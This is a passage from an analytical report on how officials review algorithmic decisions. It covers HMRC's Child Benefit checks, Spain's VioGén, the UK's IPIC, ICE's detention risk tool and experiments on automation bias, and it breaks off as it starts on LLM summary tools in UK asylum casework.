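These totals are uncertain. To clear the backlog, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they lived in the country, without sending documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible. Some of the 9,300 may have been eligible, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply, much as MiDAS had treated silence as proof of fraud. The published totals do not separate these people from those whose move abroad HMRC established. The number of claimants counted as ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 by February, and has since fallen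 a little as people asked HMRC to reconsider.

Within weeks of the problem becoming obvious, HMRC brought back a simplified PAYE check and trained the new staff to do it. A version that inexperienced workers could manage had therefore been possible. By mid-November the check had led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments automatically, more than a third of the total for eligible families. HMRC considers this version more generous than the original, so the original might have cleared fewer.

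That leaves about 9,000 eligible families whom the PAYE check did not pick out. PAYE does not cover self-employed people or parents without a job, for example. These families lost their payments because HMRC suspended payments before asking questions, as it had in the pilot. This practice did more damage than the missing check, which attracted most of the criticism.

Asking families before suspending their payments costs little by comparison. A month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117 at the 2026–27 rate. If HMRC waits a month before suspending, it risks overpaying each ineligible family that amount, which it can try to recover. Under the old default, it withheld the same amount from roughly three eligible families for every two ineligible ones.

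Eligible families also had to prove their case. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions and asked for documents that could include payslips and letters from the child's school and a doctor. An official impact assessment had predicted a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC's specialists in dealing with the public had not seen the letter before it went out.

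### Who could have stopped it

Staff running the programme decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move the PAYE check. HMRC told the auditors that these staff had felt empowered to make that decision. No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and an internal audit found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit covered whether the departments could lawfully and safely exchange the data, not what HMRC then did with the matches. HMRC did not tell the board it was dropping the check because it considered this an internal matter. The board says it would expect to hear about a major change between a pilot and a full programme. The Home Office knew the limits of its data but did not decide anybody's benefit. Peeters's split between those who hold data and those who use it fits this case closely,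 except that the department using the data had received a clear warning and had at first acted on it.

HMRC was also slow to detect the errors from its own statistics. It tracked how many claims it found ineligible and how much money it saved, but it did not directly measure what happened to families who were entitled to their payments. It learned of the trouble mainly from phone calls. Staff handled 132 calls about the programme in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. By then, members of parliament and journalists were also raising cases.

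HMRC reacted within two to four weeks. It apologised, backdated the payments it restored and offered compensation for proven loss or distress, although by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in total, to 51 people. When it resumed the programme in March 2026, it checked PAYE first and gave families a month to reply before suspending anything. It also added ferry and rail data, shortened the forms and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. In the first weeks it opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

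By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, up from 39% in the first round, which means about half of the families who have had a decision were entitled to the benefit. The final share of ineligible cases could well be higher, since HMRC took longer to settle ineligible cases than eligible ones in the first round. Most of the entitled families should only have had to answer a letter, because HMRC now suspends payments only when a family fails to reply.

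The programme did find many people who should not have been receiving the benefit, and HMRC estimates that the first round saved about £60 million. It now expects to save less over five years than the £350 million it had forecast. Marks says HMRC is considering a longer search period for absences to make up some of the difference, this time with a safeguard to exclude absences from before the family's claim.

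## Police and immigration tools that make one answer easier than the other

Spanish police officers who disagree with a score for the danger a woman faces can raise it but not lower it. British immigration officials must explain why they reject a computer's recommendation, but not why they accept one. The US immigration agency changed its risk software in stages until the software could no longer recommend releasing anyone.

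A person still makes the decision in all three systems. HMRC's temporary staff had little evidence to contradict a travel record, but even an official with good evidence and full authority can find that one answer takes more effort than the other. Designers sometimes have good reason to make one answer harder to give, because some mistakes are much worse than others.

### VioGén: from a questionnaire to police protection

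When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. Between July 2007 and January 2025 they used it for more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million assessments. Spain's Interior Ministry set out the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025.

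Officers fill in a questionnaire about the latest and any earlier violence, the man, the woman, her children and other aggravating circumstances. They mark each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". The woman never fills in the form herself, and officers are supposed to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the accused man. Officers must complete a first assessment before she leaves the police station and have up to 72 hours to finalize it.

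A fixed formula then assigns one of four levels. VioGén does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as cases accumulate.

| Level | Main measures for the woman | Main measures for the man | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, safety advice, calls or visits | A request to hand over any licensed guns | Within 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
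| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, workplace and children's school; a place in a shelter if needed | Regular checks that he is obeying court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | Help to consider moving if police have not found him | Frequent surveillance at random times; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracker | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person | Intensive monitoring of his movements | Within 72 hours |

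Each risk level adds measures to those of the level below, and police must apply them all. The review intervals begin after a first follow-up, which takes place within 15 days for the three upper levels. When VioGén flags a case as potentially lethal, police ask prosecutors for a tracker even at the medium level.

After the software assigns a level, an officer may raise it if she has seen signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but she may not lower it, either then or at a later review. In the same document, the ministry nevertheless describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not she agrees with the system.

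Despite the ban on lowering a level, police can still reduce a woman's protection in other ways. Her level can fall if a follow-up questionnaire produces a lower result. Police can also close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and the officer judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. Before closing the case, they must contact her at least once, preferably in person, and reassess her after the first court decision. An officer who thinks a score is too high could also adjust the questionnaire answers to lower it, as some Polish clerks did, although the requirement to check several sources makes this harder.

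### How often Spanish police keep the score

Police reportedly keep VioGén's score in about 95% of cases. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) takes this figure from a report by Eticas, which audits algorithms, and notes that Eticas had only limited data. reframe[Tech], a German project on the social effects of algorithms, traces the figure to a 2014 study. Journalists still repeat it, and officials have given it too, but it does not measure how police use the 2025 version.

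The 95% figure also leaves out some disagreement. The rule was meant to let officers raise the level when they think a woman is in more danger than the score suggests, but they have to accept a score they think is too high. The 95% may therefore include many scores that officers would have lowered if they could. It is better evidence that officers seldom raise scores than that they agree with them.

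VioGén scored some women's risk too low. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, cites official figures showing that since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. ABC News later gave a total of 274. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of the killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

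The scores may still have been useful despite that 56%. Since most women score near the bottom, many killings will follow low scores even if the system ranks women fairly well. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 3% of victims receive a score of medium or above. If the true share were 10%, the other 43 killings would have occurred among a tenth of the women, at about seven times the rate among the rest. Women with higher scores also received more protection, which may have prevented some killings and made the scores look less accurate than they were.

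For the 55 women, though, the score required police to give them little more than advice and a telephone number. We cannot tell from the figures how many of them were in danger that an officer could have recognised at the time. Officers had the power to act on any signs of danger, but no rule about overrides would have helped in cases where there were none.

Eticas argues that VioGén gives too little weight to psychological violence and newer forms of non-physical abuse. It also found that, among women who were killed, those without children had systematically received lower scores than those with children. Officers can correct such errors only by noticing them and raising scores one at a time. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, few police have training in gender-based violence, and some of those without it rely blindly on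 the result.

The 2025 rules dropped the old bottom level, "not appreciated", often translated as "negligible". The ministry says it did so because some women at that level were later attacked, sometimes seriously. In earlier ministry figures, about 8% of women at that level reported further harm, compared with 14% at the low level. "Low" now means roughly the risk expected for an average victim. This is more accurate, since some victims' organisations say that reporting an abuser is itself dangerous and that no woman who does so is at low risk. However, changing the label does not make the formula better at identifying which women will be attacked again.

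### IPIC: explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select migrants and recommend decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions and applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens living in Britain could keep their right to stay after Brexit. IPIC uses data about people's health, vulnerabilities and time in detention, as well as location records from GPS tags.

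Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Suppose an official receives 60 recommendations in a day and must spend five minutes explaining each one she rejects. Rejecting six would take half an hour of writing that she could avoid by accepting them all. She might still reject a recommendation that looked plainly wrong, but she has a reason to accept the doubtful ones. Polish clerks also had to justify their overrides, and they feared that supervisors would question them later.

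The difference in deadlines adds to the effect. Officials have less time to change their minds after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one, so they are more likely to switch to acceptance than to rejection.

There is a reasonable case for requiring officials to explain rejections, because explanations can reveal faults in the tool and make it harder to block a recommendation out of favouritism or carelessness. But officials can also accept a recommendation carelessly, and in an enforcement case acceptance moves someone closer to deportation. IPIC's rule does not require them to explain an acceptance. Privacy International points out that the Home Office has listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status in thousands of cases, so some recommendations probably rest on bad records. The migrants concerned could often point out the mistake, but the Home Office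 does not tell them that it has used the tool.

The design's overall harm to migrants is hard to judge because the Home Office has refused to say which actions and decisions IPIC recommends. If IPIC sometimes recommends a favourable step, such as relaxing someone's bail conditions, the same design would make that step easier. Privacy International infers from the unequal workload that officials may rubber-stamp recommendations, but it does not report how often they reject them.

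The government replies that IPIC helps staff prioritise their work and that a human remains responsible for each decision. This doesn't address the criticism that rejecting a recommendation is harder for that person than accepting it. The Home Office has also defended its secrecy by saying that migrants who knew more about the tool could submit false information to get a better result. Privacy International thinks this makes no sense for a general description of what the tool recommends, which would not explain how to influence the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy and information regulator, nevertheless ruled that the Home Office had been entitled to withhold the remaining redacted material under the exemption for immigration controls.

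In *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), Privacy International reports that it brought a broader complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It challenged the processing of migrants' data through IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO could ban any unlawful use. It is not clear whether the ICO has reached a decision.

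### ICE: removing release from the list

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) must decide whether to hold many of the people it arrests while their immigration cases continue. More than 350,000 people a year are detained through ICE, according to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020). In 2012, the agency introduced the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to hold and whom to release. Evans and Koulish were the first researchers to gain access to the algorithm behind it.

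According to a complaint against ICE, summarised in the federal court's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), the tool could originally recommend release without payment, release on bond (a deposit of money) or detention without bond, or refer the decision to a supervisor. From 2015, ICE modified the tool so that it no longer recommended bond. In mid-2017 it also removed release without payment. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the decision to a supervisor, even for a person with strong family ties and no sign of being dangerous.

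Everyone who had the power to release people kept it after the change. Supervisors gained a larger formal role, because cases that might once have received a recommendation to release now either went to them or received a recommendation to detain. But the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), which brought the lawsuit with the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, alleged that supervisors in ICE's New York office almost always ordered detention. It also alleged that the office treated recommendations to detain as binding and hardly ever departed from them.

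According to Midpage's summary of *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), the plaintiffs submitted an analysis of ICE's data in which the share of people released on bond or without payment fell from around 30–40% in 2013 and 2014 to around 1–2% in 2018 and 2019.

The software change probably does not account for the whole fall. The plaintiffs allege that the New York office adopted a blanket policy of refusing release at about the same time, and a supervisor following that policy would have detained people whatever the tool recommended. Officers elsewhere in the country also used the modified tool, so comparing release rates across offices would help separate the tool's effect from the policy's.

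Removing the option also made harsh decisions harder to see in the records. Suppose the original tool recommended release for 35 of 100 people, and officers detained 10 of those 35 anyway. The records would show 10 overrides, which a manager or a court could ask about. After the change, the tool might refer all 35 to a supervisor who detained them all. The records would then show no overrides, even though 25 more people were detained.

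*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study based on records its researchers obtained under freedom of information law, describes how this reversed the tool's purpose. The tool was supposed to strongly discourage ICE officers from detaining low-risk people, but officers in the New York area detained them wholesale. The plaintiffs also claim that the 2017 modification classified significantly more people as risks. If so, even an official who ignored the recommendation and looked only at the risk rating would have been more likely than before to see a person rated as a risk.

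### What the New York court could change

The lawsuit began on 28 February 2020, and a federal judge soon issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. According to the ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*, the order required the New York office to stop detaining nearly everyone it arrested. Officers had to decide within 48 hours of an arrest whether the person was dangerous or likely to flee.

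In December 2020 the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the order. In that motion, NYCLU cited an ICE witness's testimony that the agency had not identified any substantive policy or practice to change. ICE had made limited changes, including a new form, but was still using the tool as modified in 2017.

The two sides later settled, and the agreement gave everyone the New York office arrested the right to a fair assessment for release, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. But by March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers were back in court, saying the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. That was a detention rate of 99.8%, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), which implies a total of roughly 500 people. Most of the period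 fell before the change of president in January 2025, so the new administration's policies cannot fully explain the rate. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, which follows the case under its later name, lists it as ongoing.

Some of those 500 people may have been dangerous or likely to flee, and a change in who was arrested could raise the detention rate. But careful individual assessments seem very unlikely to find only one person suitable for release. A court can order an official to consider each case, but she can appear to comply by filling in a form and reaching the answer her office expects.

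### When a one-sided rule is a precaution

The three designs favour different outcomes and leave different evidence behind.

| | VioGén | IPIC | ICE's tool after 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official may do | Keep the level or raise it | Accept or reject the recommendation | Detain or release |
| What the design favours | More protection | Acceptance | Detention |
| How it does so | Police cannot lower the level | Only a rejection needs an explanation, and an acceptance is final sooner | The tool never recommends release |
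| What is known about the result | Police kept about 95% of scores in old data | No known rejection rate | Releases in New York fell to about 1–2% |

VioGén's rule is the easiest to defend, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that giving too little protection to a woman in danger does *r* times as much harm as giving unnecessary protection to a woman who is safe. Let *q* be the share of an officer's changes that are correct. Raising scores then does more good than harm if

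*q* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

while lowering them does so only if

*q* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

When *r* is 1, both conditions become the earlier rule that more than half of the changes must be correct. If underprotection is ten times worse than overprotection, raising scores helps even if the officer is right in only 10% of the cases she changes, but lowering them helps only if she is right in more than 91%. A ministry that doubts its officers can be that accurate has good reason to forbid them from lowering scores.

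The argument depends on unnecessary protection doing little harm, which isn't always true. Officers guarding a woman who is safe cannot guard somebody else, so a score that is too high may leave another woman exposed. The accused man may also face surveillance before any court has convicted him. VioGén limits these harms by requiring frequent reviews at the upper levels, where protection takes the most resources and is most intrusive. Police must review an extreme score within 72 hours, and the new answers can lower it.

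The same reasoning is an argument against IPIC's rule when the tool recommends deportation. An official who wrongly rejects such a recommendation can usually return to the case, while a person wrongly deported may lose a home, a job and contact with family. If officials have to explain only one answer, it should be acceptance. Requiring an explanation for both would be fairer, but staff under pressure might copy the same sentence into every file. Giving officials longer to withdraw an acceptance would be a simple improvement.

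Precaution could justify ICE leaning towards detention in doubtful cases, because someone it releases may disappear or commit a crime. It can't justify a tool that also recommends detention for people who pose little risk, because detention is certain to harm them and the events it is meant to prevent are unlikely. A precautionary tool also has to let the facts of a case change its advice. VioGén's software can still assign any of its four levels, including the lowest, and a woman's level can fall as her situation changes. After 2017, no facts about a person could make ICE's tool recommend release, and the New York supervisors who could have chosen release almost never did.

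VioGén's formal rule favours protecting the woman, but it does not address the workload that gives officers a reason to leave her risk score alone. An officer who raises the score from low to medium commits their unit to patrols, escorts and monthly reviews, while keeping the score creates no extra work. If the higher level requires more than the unit can provide, the officer has to report the problem to someone who can assign more staff.

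## Experiments on how people review algorithmic advice

A Polish clerk who accepted a profile might have agreed with it, trusted the software, run out of time or feared her supervisor. These reasons are hard to separate using office records because they were all present at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. If two groups judge the same defendants and only one group sees a risk score, any consistent difference between their answers comes from the score. Researchers can test whether the source of advice matters by telling half the participants that it came from a computer and the other half that the same advice came from an expert. They can also vary the presentation, for instance by showing the advice before or after people have made up their own minds.

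Most of these experiments use members of the public, who answer online and whose answers affect nobody. The few that have used judges, civil servants or other professionals have had more mixed results.

### Members of the public as bail judges

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 Americans do part of a bail judge's job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. The profiles gave the defendant's age, alleged offence, criminal record, race and gender. A randomly chosen group also saw a prediction from a risk score that Green and Chen had built from the same facts, except race and gender.

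All the defendants had in fact been released, so the researchers knew what each one had done. They avoided the problem of unseen outcomes that complicates the studies of working courts, although the results don't cover the kind of defendant whom judges usually jail. They measured accuracy as

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the prediction and *y* is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 if he did neither. A participant who gave a defendant a 20% risk earned 0.96 if he behaved well and 0.36 if he did not. Higher accuracy also meant a larger bonus.

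| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (maximum 1) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

A false positive here is a defendant whom a participant or the score rated above 50% risk, but who then behaved well. Seeing the score improved participants' results on both measures, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw the score outperformed it over their 25 cases, and some of them were probably lucky.

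The differences in accuracy are small because the task was hard for everyone. About 30% of the released defendants in Green and Chen's full dataset missed court or were arrested again. If the same was true of the 500 people whose profiles they used, a participant who answered "30%" every time would have had an average accuracy of about 0.79, slightly higher than the typical participant who had the score. The score was only a little more accurate than answering "30%" every time. Green and Chen report that it was about as accurate as tools used in real courts, so a judge reviewing one of those tools may also gain little by following it closely and have little chance of improving on it.

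### Telling good advice from bad

Green and Chen's participants rated the score's accuracy and fairness, but neither rating was significantly related to how accurate or fair the score had actually been on the defendants they saw. Participants who felt more confident tended to do slightly worse. Participants did have a fair idea of how heavily the score had influenced them.

This was a hard test. Everyone saw the same algorithm, and it performed better for some participants than for others only because they were given different sets of 25 defendants. Participants apparently did not learn how those defendants had behaved, so they had almost nothing to judge the algorithm by. But officials often lack this feedback too, and an agency that expects them to spot a failing algorithm relies on much the same ability.

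A follow-up study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), added a lending task and several ways of presenting the score. However the score was presented, participants failed to rely on it more when it performed better.

In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, 292 people chose whether to take a prediction from an algorithm or from another participant, and some could then adjust it. Being able to adjust the prediction made people about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, and the final decisions became less accurate overall. An agency that promises officials the final say might likewise find staff more willing to adopt the system but no better at correcting it.

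Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require. The experiments with the public support this claim. The Allegheny screeners are an exception. They followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and they had records to check the scores against.

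### How a risk score changes what people care about

A bail judge has to predict what a defendant will do and then decide how much risk justifies jail. Defenders of risk scores usually say that the score helps with the prediction and leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the judge. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this claim with 2,140 members of the public, using bail decisions and applications for government home-improvement loans.

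Comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot settle the question, because someone who sees a high score and jails the defendant may have learned that he is riskier than he looked. Two earlier experiments had this limitation. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw a risk score. In the other, which asked 340 judges to make simulated sentencing decisions, seeing a score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

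Green and Chen therefore compared people who believed the risk was the same. Suppose 100 participants who haven't seen the score think a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court or being arrested, and 30 of them would jail him. Another 100 who have seen the score also put his risk at 40%, but 36 would jail him. Since both groups estimate the same risk, the six extra detentions come from the weight people give to risk.

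In both tasks, seeing the score made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed the weight they gave to risk. In the bail task, they reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk and granted 8.3% less aid.

Participants gave more weight to risk even though nobody had told them to. Green and Chen's explanation is that the score presents risk as a number, while other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's need for a safer house, have no number. If officials react the same way, an agency that meant only to inform its staff will have changed its policy, and its override log won't show this. A loan office that had been ignoring the risk of default might welcome more caution, but someone should make that choice openly.

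### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust algorithms too little and sometimes too much. Lee and colleagues summarise one line of research in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still performs better than the human alternative. In another, members of the public give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

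Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who named selective adherence, tested for it and for automation bias in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first study, of 605 people, participants followed the prediction no more when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the expert. A second study of 904 people produced the same result.

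The finding of "no automation bias" means only that labeling advice as algorithmic did not increase people's trust in it. They may still have trusted both algorithmic and human advice too much. An official who defers to a risk score might have deferred just as readily to a specialist's memo. If so, neither warning her about computers nor replacing the software with a human adviser would solve the problem.

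The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference. Even fair predictions could therefore lead to unfair decisions, because people would be more likely to act on negative predictions about some teachers than about others.

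For the third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This is the most direct evidence available on whether officials behave like the public in this respect, and it suggests that they may not. But the study took place shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, which gave Dutch civil servants reason to be wary of an algorithm that singled out minorities. The result should last if it comes from training and professional norms, but it may fade if it comes from the scandal. Repeating the study some years later, or in a country without such a scandal, would help to separate the two explanations.

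Green and Chen found a related pattern among their American participants. They measured the score's influence on predictions about each defendant as

(*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *r* is the score's prediction, *c* is the average prediction of people who did not see it and *t* is the average of those who did. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 whatever the defendant's race. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. If people would have put a defendant's risk at 30% and the score said 50%, those figures imply a revised estimate of about 44% for a Black defendant and 41% for a white one.

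The gaps between the score and people's own estimates were usually smaller than in that example. On average, a higher score raised the estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. Green and Chen tested this difference in two ways, and it was statistically significant in only one.

Participants also chose a higher risk than the score's in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race was not significantly associated with these departures once Green and Chen accounted for the other facts in the profiles. Participants raised their risk estimates for people with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants in the data had more of both on average, but the score had already counted the convictions. A judge who raises her estimate because of a defendant's long record makes the same mistake if the score already counted that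 record, and she can make it without any prejudice.

### Admissions officers and a score that could have been different

Lee and colleagues tested whether experienced admissions officers at a selective American university followed an algorithm's score instead of using their own judgment. The test relied on the fact that two equally good models can rate the same applicant differently because of choices unrelated to the applicant, such as which years of data the developers used to train them.

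In one experiment, two models predicted whether a university would admit an applicant. One was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they placed 73% of applicants on different steps of a ten-step scale, with an average gap of about two steps for those applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

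It would be unethical to deliberately show a real admissions officer a worse score than an applicant deserved. The design avoids this problem because neither model was known to be inferior.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when reviewers saw the higher score (about 4.4% versus 4.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, and Lee and colleagues found no sign of it among applicants whom at least one model had placed near the top.

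The experiment's data rule out an effect on admission chances of much more than one percentage point. However, the university admitted so few of these applicants that one point would have been about a quarter of an applicant's chances. The officers therefore did not simply copy the score, but it may have influenced them modestly, by enough to matter to these applicants.

Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers ignored the score altogether or used it but treated a gap of two steps as unimportant. They describe the scores as meaningful inputs because the university admitted high-scoring applicants more often, but that is weak evidence that officers used them. They had trained the models to predict admission, so the scores would have correlated with the decisions even if no officer had looked at the scores.

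The experiment also did not test whether the officers chose well. It measured only whether their decisions moved with the score, and admissions has no agreed right answer to compare them with. An officer who ignores an arbitrary score avoids its errors but also misses any accurate information it contains.

The setting made it easy for officers to use their own judgment. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention and attached no cut-off or recommendation to it. Officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and a tradition of weighing the whole application. Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers worked with an algorithm to help students. The researchers there estimated that advisers had plausibly chosen about two-thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm did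 not have. Both universities differ from an office where the default takes effect unless a clerk types a reason.

### Changing the screen or the order of judgement

If reviewers defer too much to algorithmic advice or override it badly, an agency can try presenting the advice differently. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, almost always on members of the public.

Some review formats make people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's, so that they cannot start from its answer. Green and Chen's second experiment tested this format among others. Some formats improved predictions, but none enabled participants to judge the score's accuracy or removed the racial bias in how they used it. In the first experiment, 79 of the 156 participants who described their method said they had started from the score, and 58 said they had formed their own view first. Both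 groups averaged 0.79 for accuracy, while those who simply followed the score averaged 0.81. Participants chose their own methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that members of the public who were predicting new arrests did not anchor on the risk score. If people don't anchor, asking them to judge before they see the score has little effect on anchoring. The Colorado child-protection teams did hear the whole report before checking for a score, but the trial did not compare that order with the opposite one. Judging first also takes time, because the official has to reach a view on every case, including those where she would have agreed with the algorithm.

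Several experiments found that people accept wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one, perhaps because being given reasons reassures them. In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. Explanations did reduce their reliance on wrong advice when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Participants also checked more carefully when a correct answer paid more.

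The results of the maze studies fit satisficing better than blind trust, since people weighed the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. A list of the ten factors behind a score is not much use to a benefits official who has to open another database to verify each one. A line saying "no wages recorded since March", with a link to the wage record, might be more useful. No officials took part in the maze studies, and checking a reason in most casework takes longer than following a line through a maze.

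A more forceful approach is to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agency with tired staff might therefore find that these designs help least with the reviewers who are most likely to accept advice without thinking.

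These designs applied before reviewers accepted or rejected the algorithm's advice, so unlike the typed justifications in Poland and in the British immigration tool, they did not make accepting it easier than rejecting it.

Agencies could also show how uncertain the algorithm is. One way, suggested by the American admissions models, is to display both scores when two good models disagree. Lee and colleagues did not try this, since their experiment depended on showing only one score. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) instead gave people more time on cases where the system had low confidence. Together with an explanation, the extra time made people less likely to stick with the system's answer when its confidence was low and the answer was wrong. That time has to come from other cases, and the approach cannot help when an algorithm gives wrong answers with high confidence, as Michigan's fraud system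 did with averaged wages. This experiment did not use officials either.

All of these remedies focus on the professional who reviews the algorithm's advice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight concentrates on this professional and neglects whether the person affected by the decision can understand and question it. In several of the benefit cases, that person could have supplied the correction the official lacked.

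### From paid volunteers to public officials

Green and Chen accept that laypeople in an experiment are not experts making real decisions, but give reasons to expect similar behaviour. Studies have found that judges show cognitive and racial biases much as the public does. Financial professionals are more prone than laypeople to avoid losses, and also more prone to become cautious after being reminded of risk, even when they are highly experienced. Green and Chen also note that participants in their earlier experiments behaved much like judges in studies of working courts, and they cite a study in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did.

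Fogliato and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these experiments reflect how judges decide. Their participants assessed most cases in less than ten seconds, and often predicted an arrest even when they thought one unlikely. Judges' decisions also depended partly on factors unrelated to the chance of another arrest, which an experiment that asks only for predictions leaves out. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the median participant finished the instructions, two surveys and all 25 defendants in 12 minutes. That is under half a minute per defendant, much less than even a five-minute bail hearing allows.

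The studies of professionals do not all agree. The 340 judges changed their simulated sentences when they saw a score, while the Dutch civil servants showed no selective adherence and the admissions officers barely reacted to which score they saw. Part of the difference may come from how much information reviewers had besides the score, as seemed to be the case in Allegheny. An admissions officer can base a decision on essays and letters, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw little that the score had not already used. This explanation is a guess, since the studies are few and their tasks differ so much. An experiment could test it by giving the same officials some files with little information and others with more.

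Researchers can address the gap in training by recruiting officials, but the consequences of a decision are harder to reproduce. Green and Chen paid participants more for accurate predictions, and nobody reprimanded them for disagreeing with the score. The clerks in Poland and the judges in Kentucky had reason to worry about blame. An experiment without supervisors or blame will probably understate how often such officials defer to the score, even if it correctly measures their ability to spot a wrong one. It may also overstate how well remedies work, because a prompt that makes a volunteer think again for a few seconds may do little for a clerk who already doubts the score but would rather not say so.

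## Language models that prepare the case file: asylum decisions in the United Kingdom

In most of the earlier cases, the official received a score, flag or recommendation alongside the file. Since April 2026, British officials who decide asylum claims have had one tool that summarises the interview transcript in a claimant's file and another that answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, so the officials have no recommendation to override. But they may form their view of a claim from text that the software wrote, and if that text omits an important fact, nothing on their screens will show the omission.

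Both tools use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text in response to a request.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

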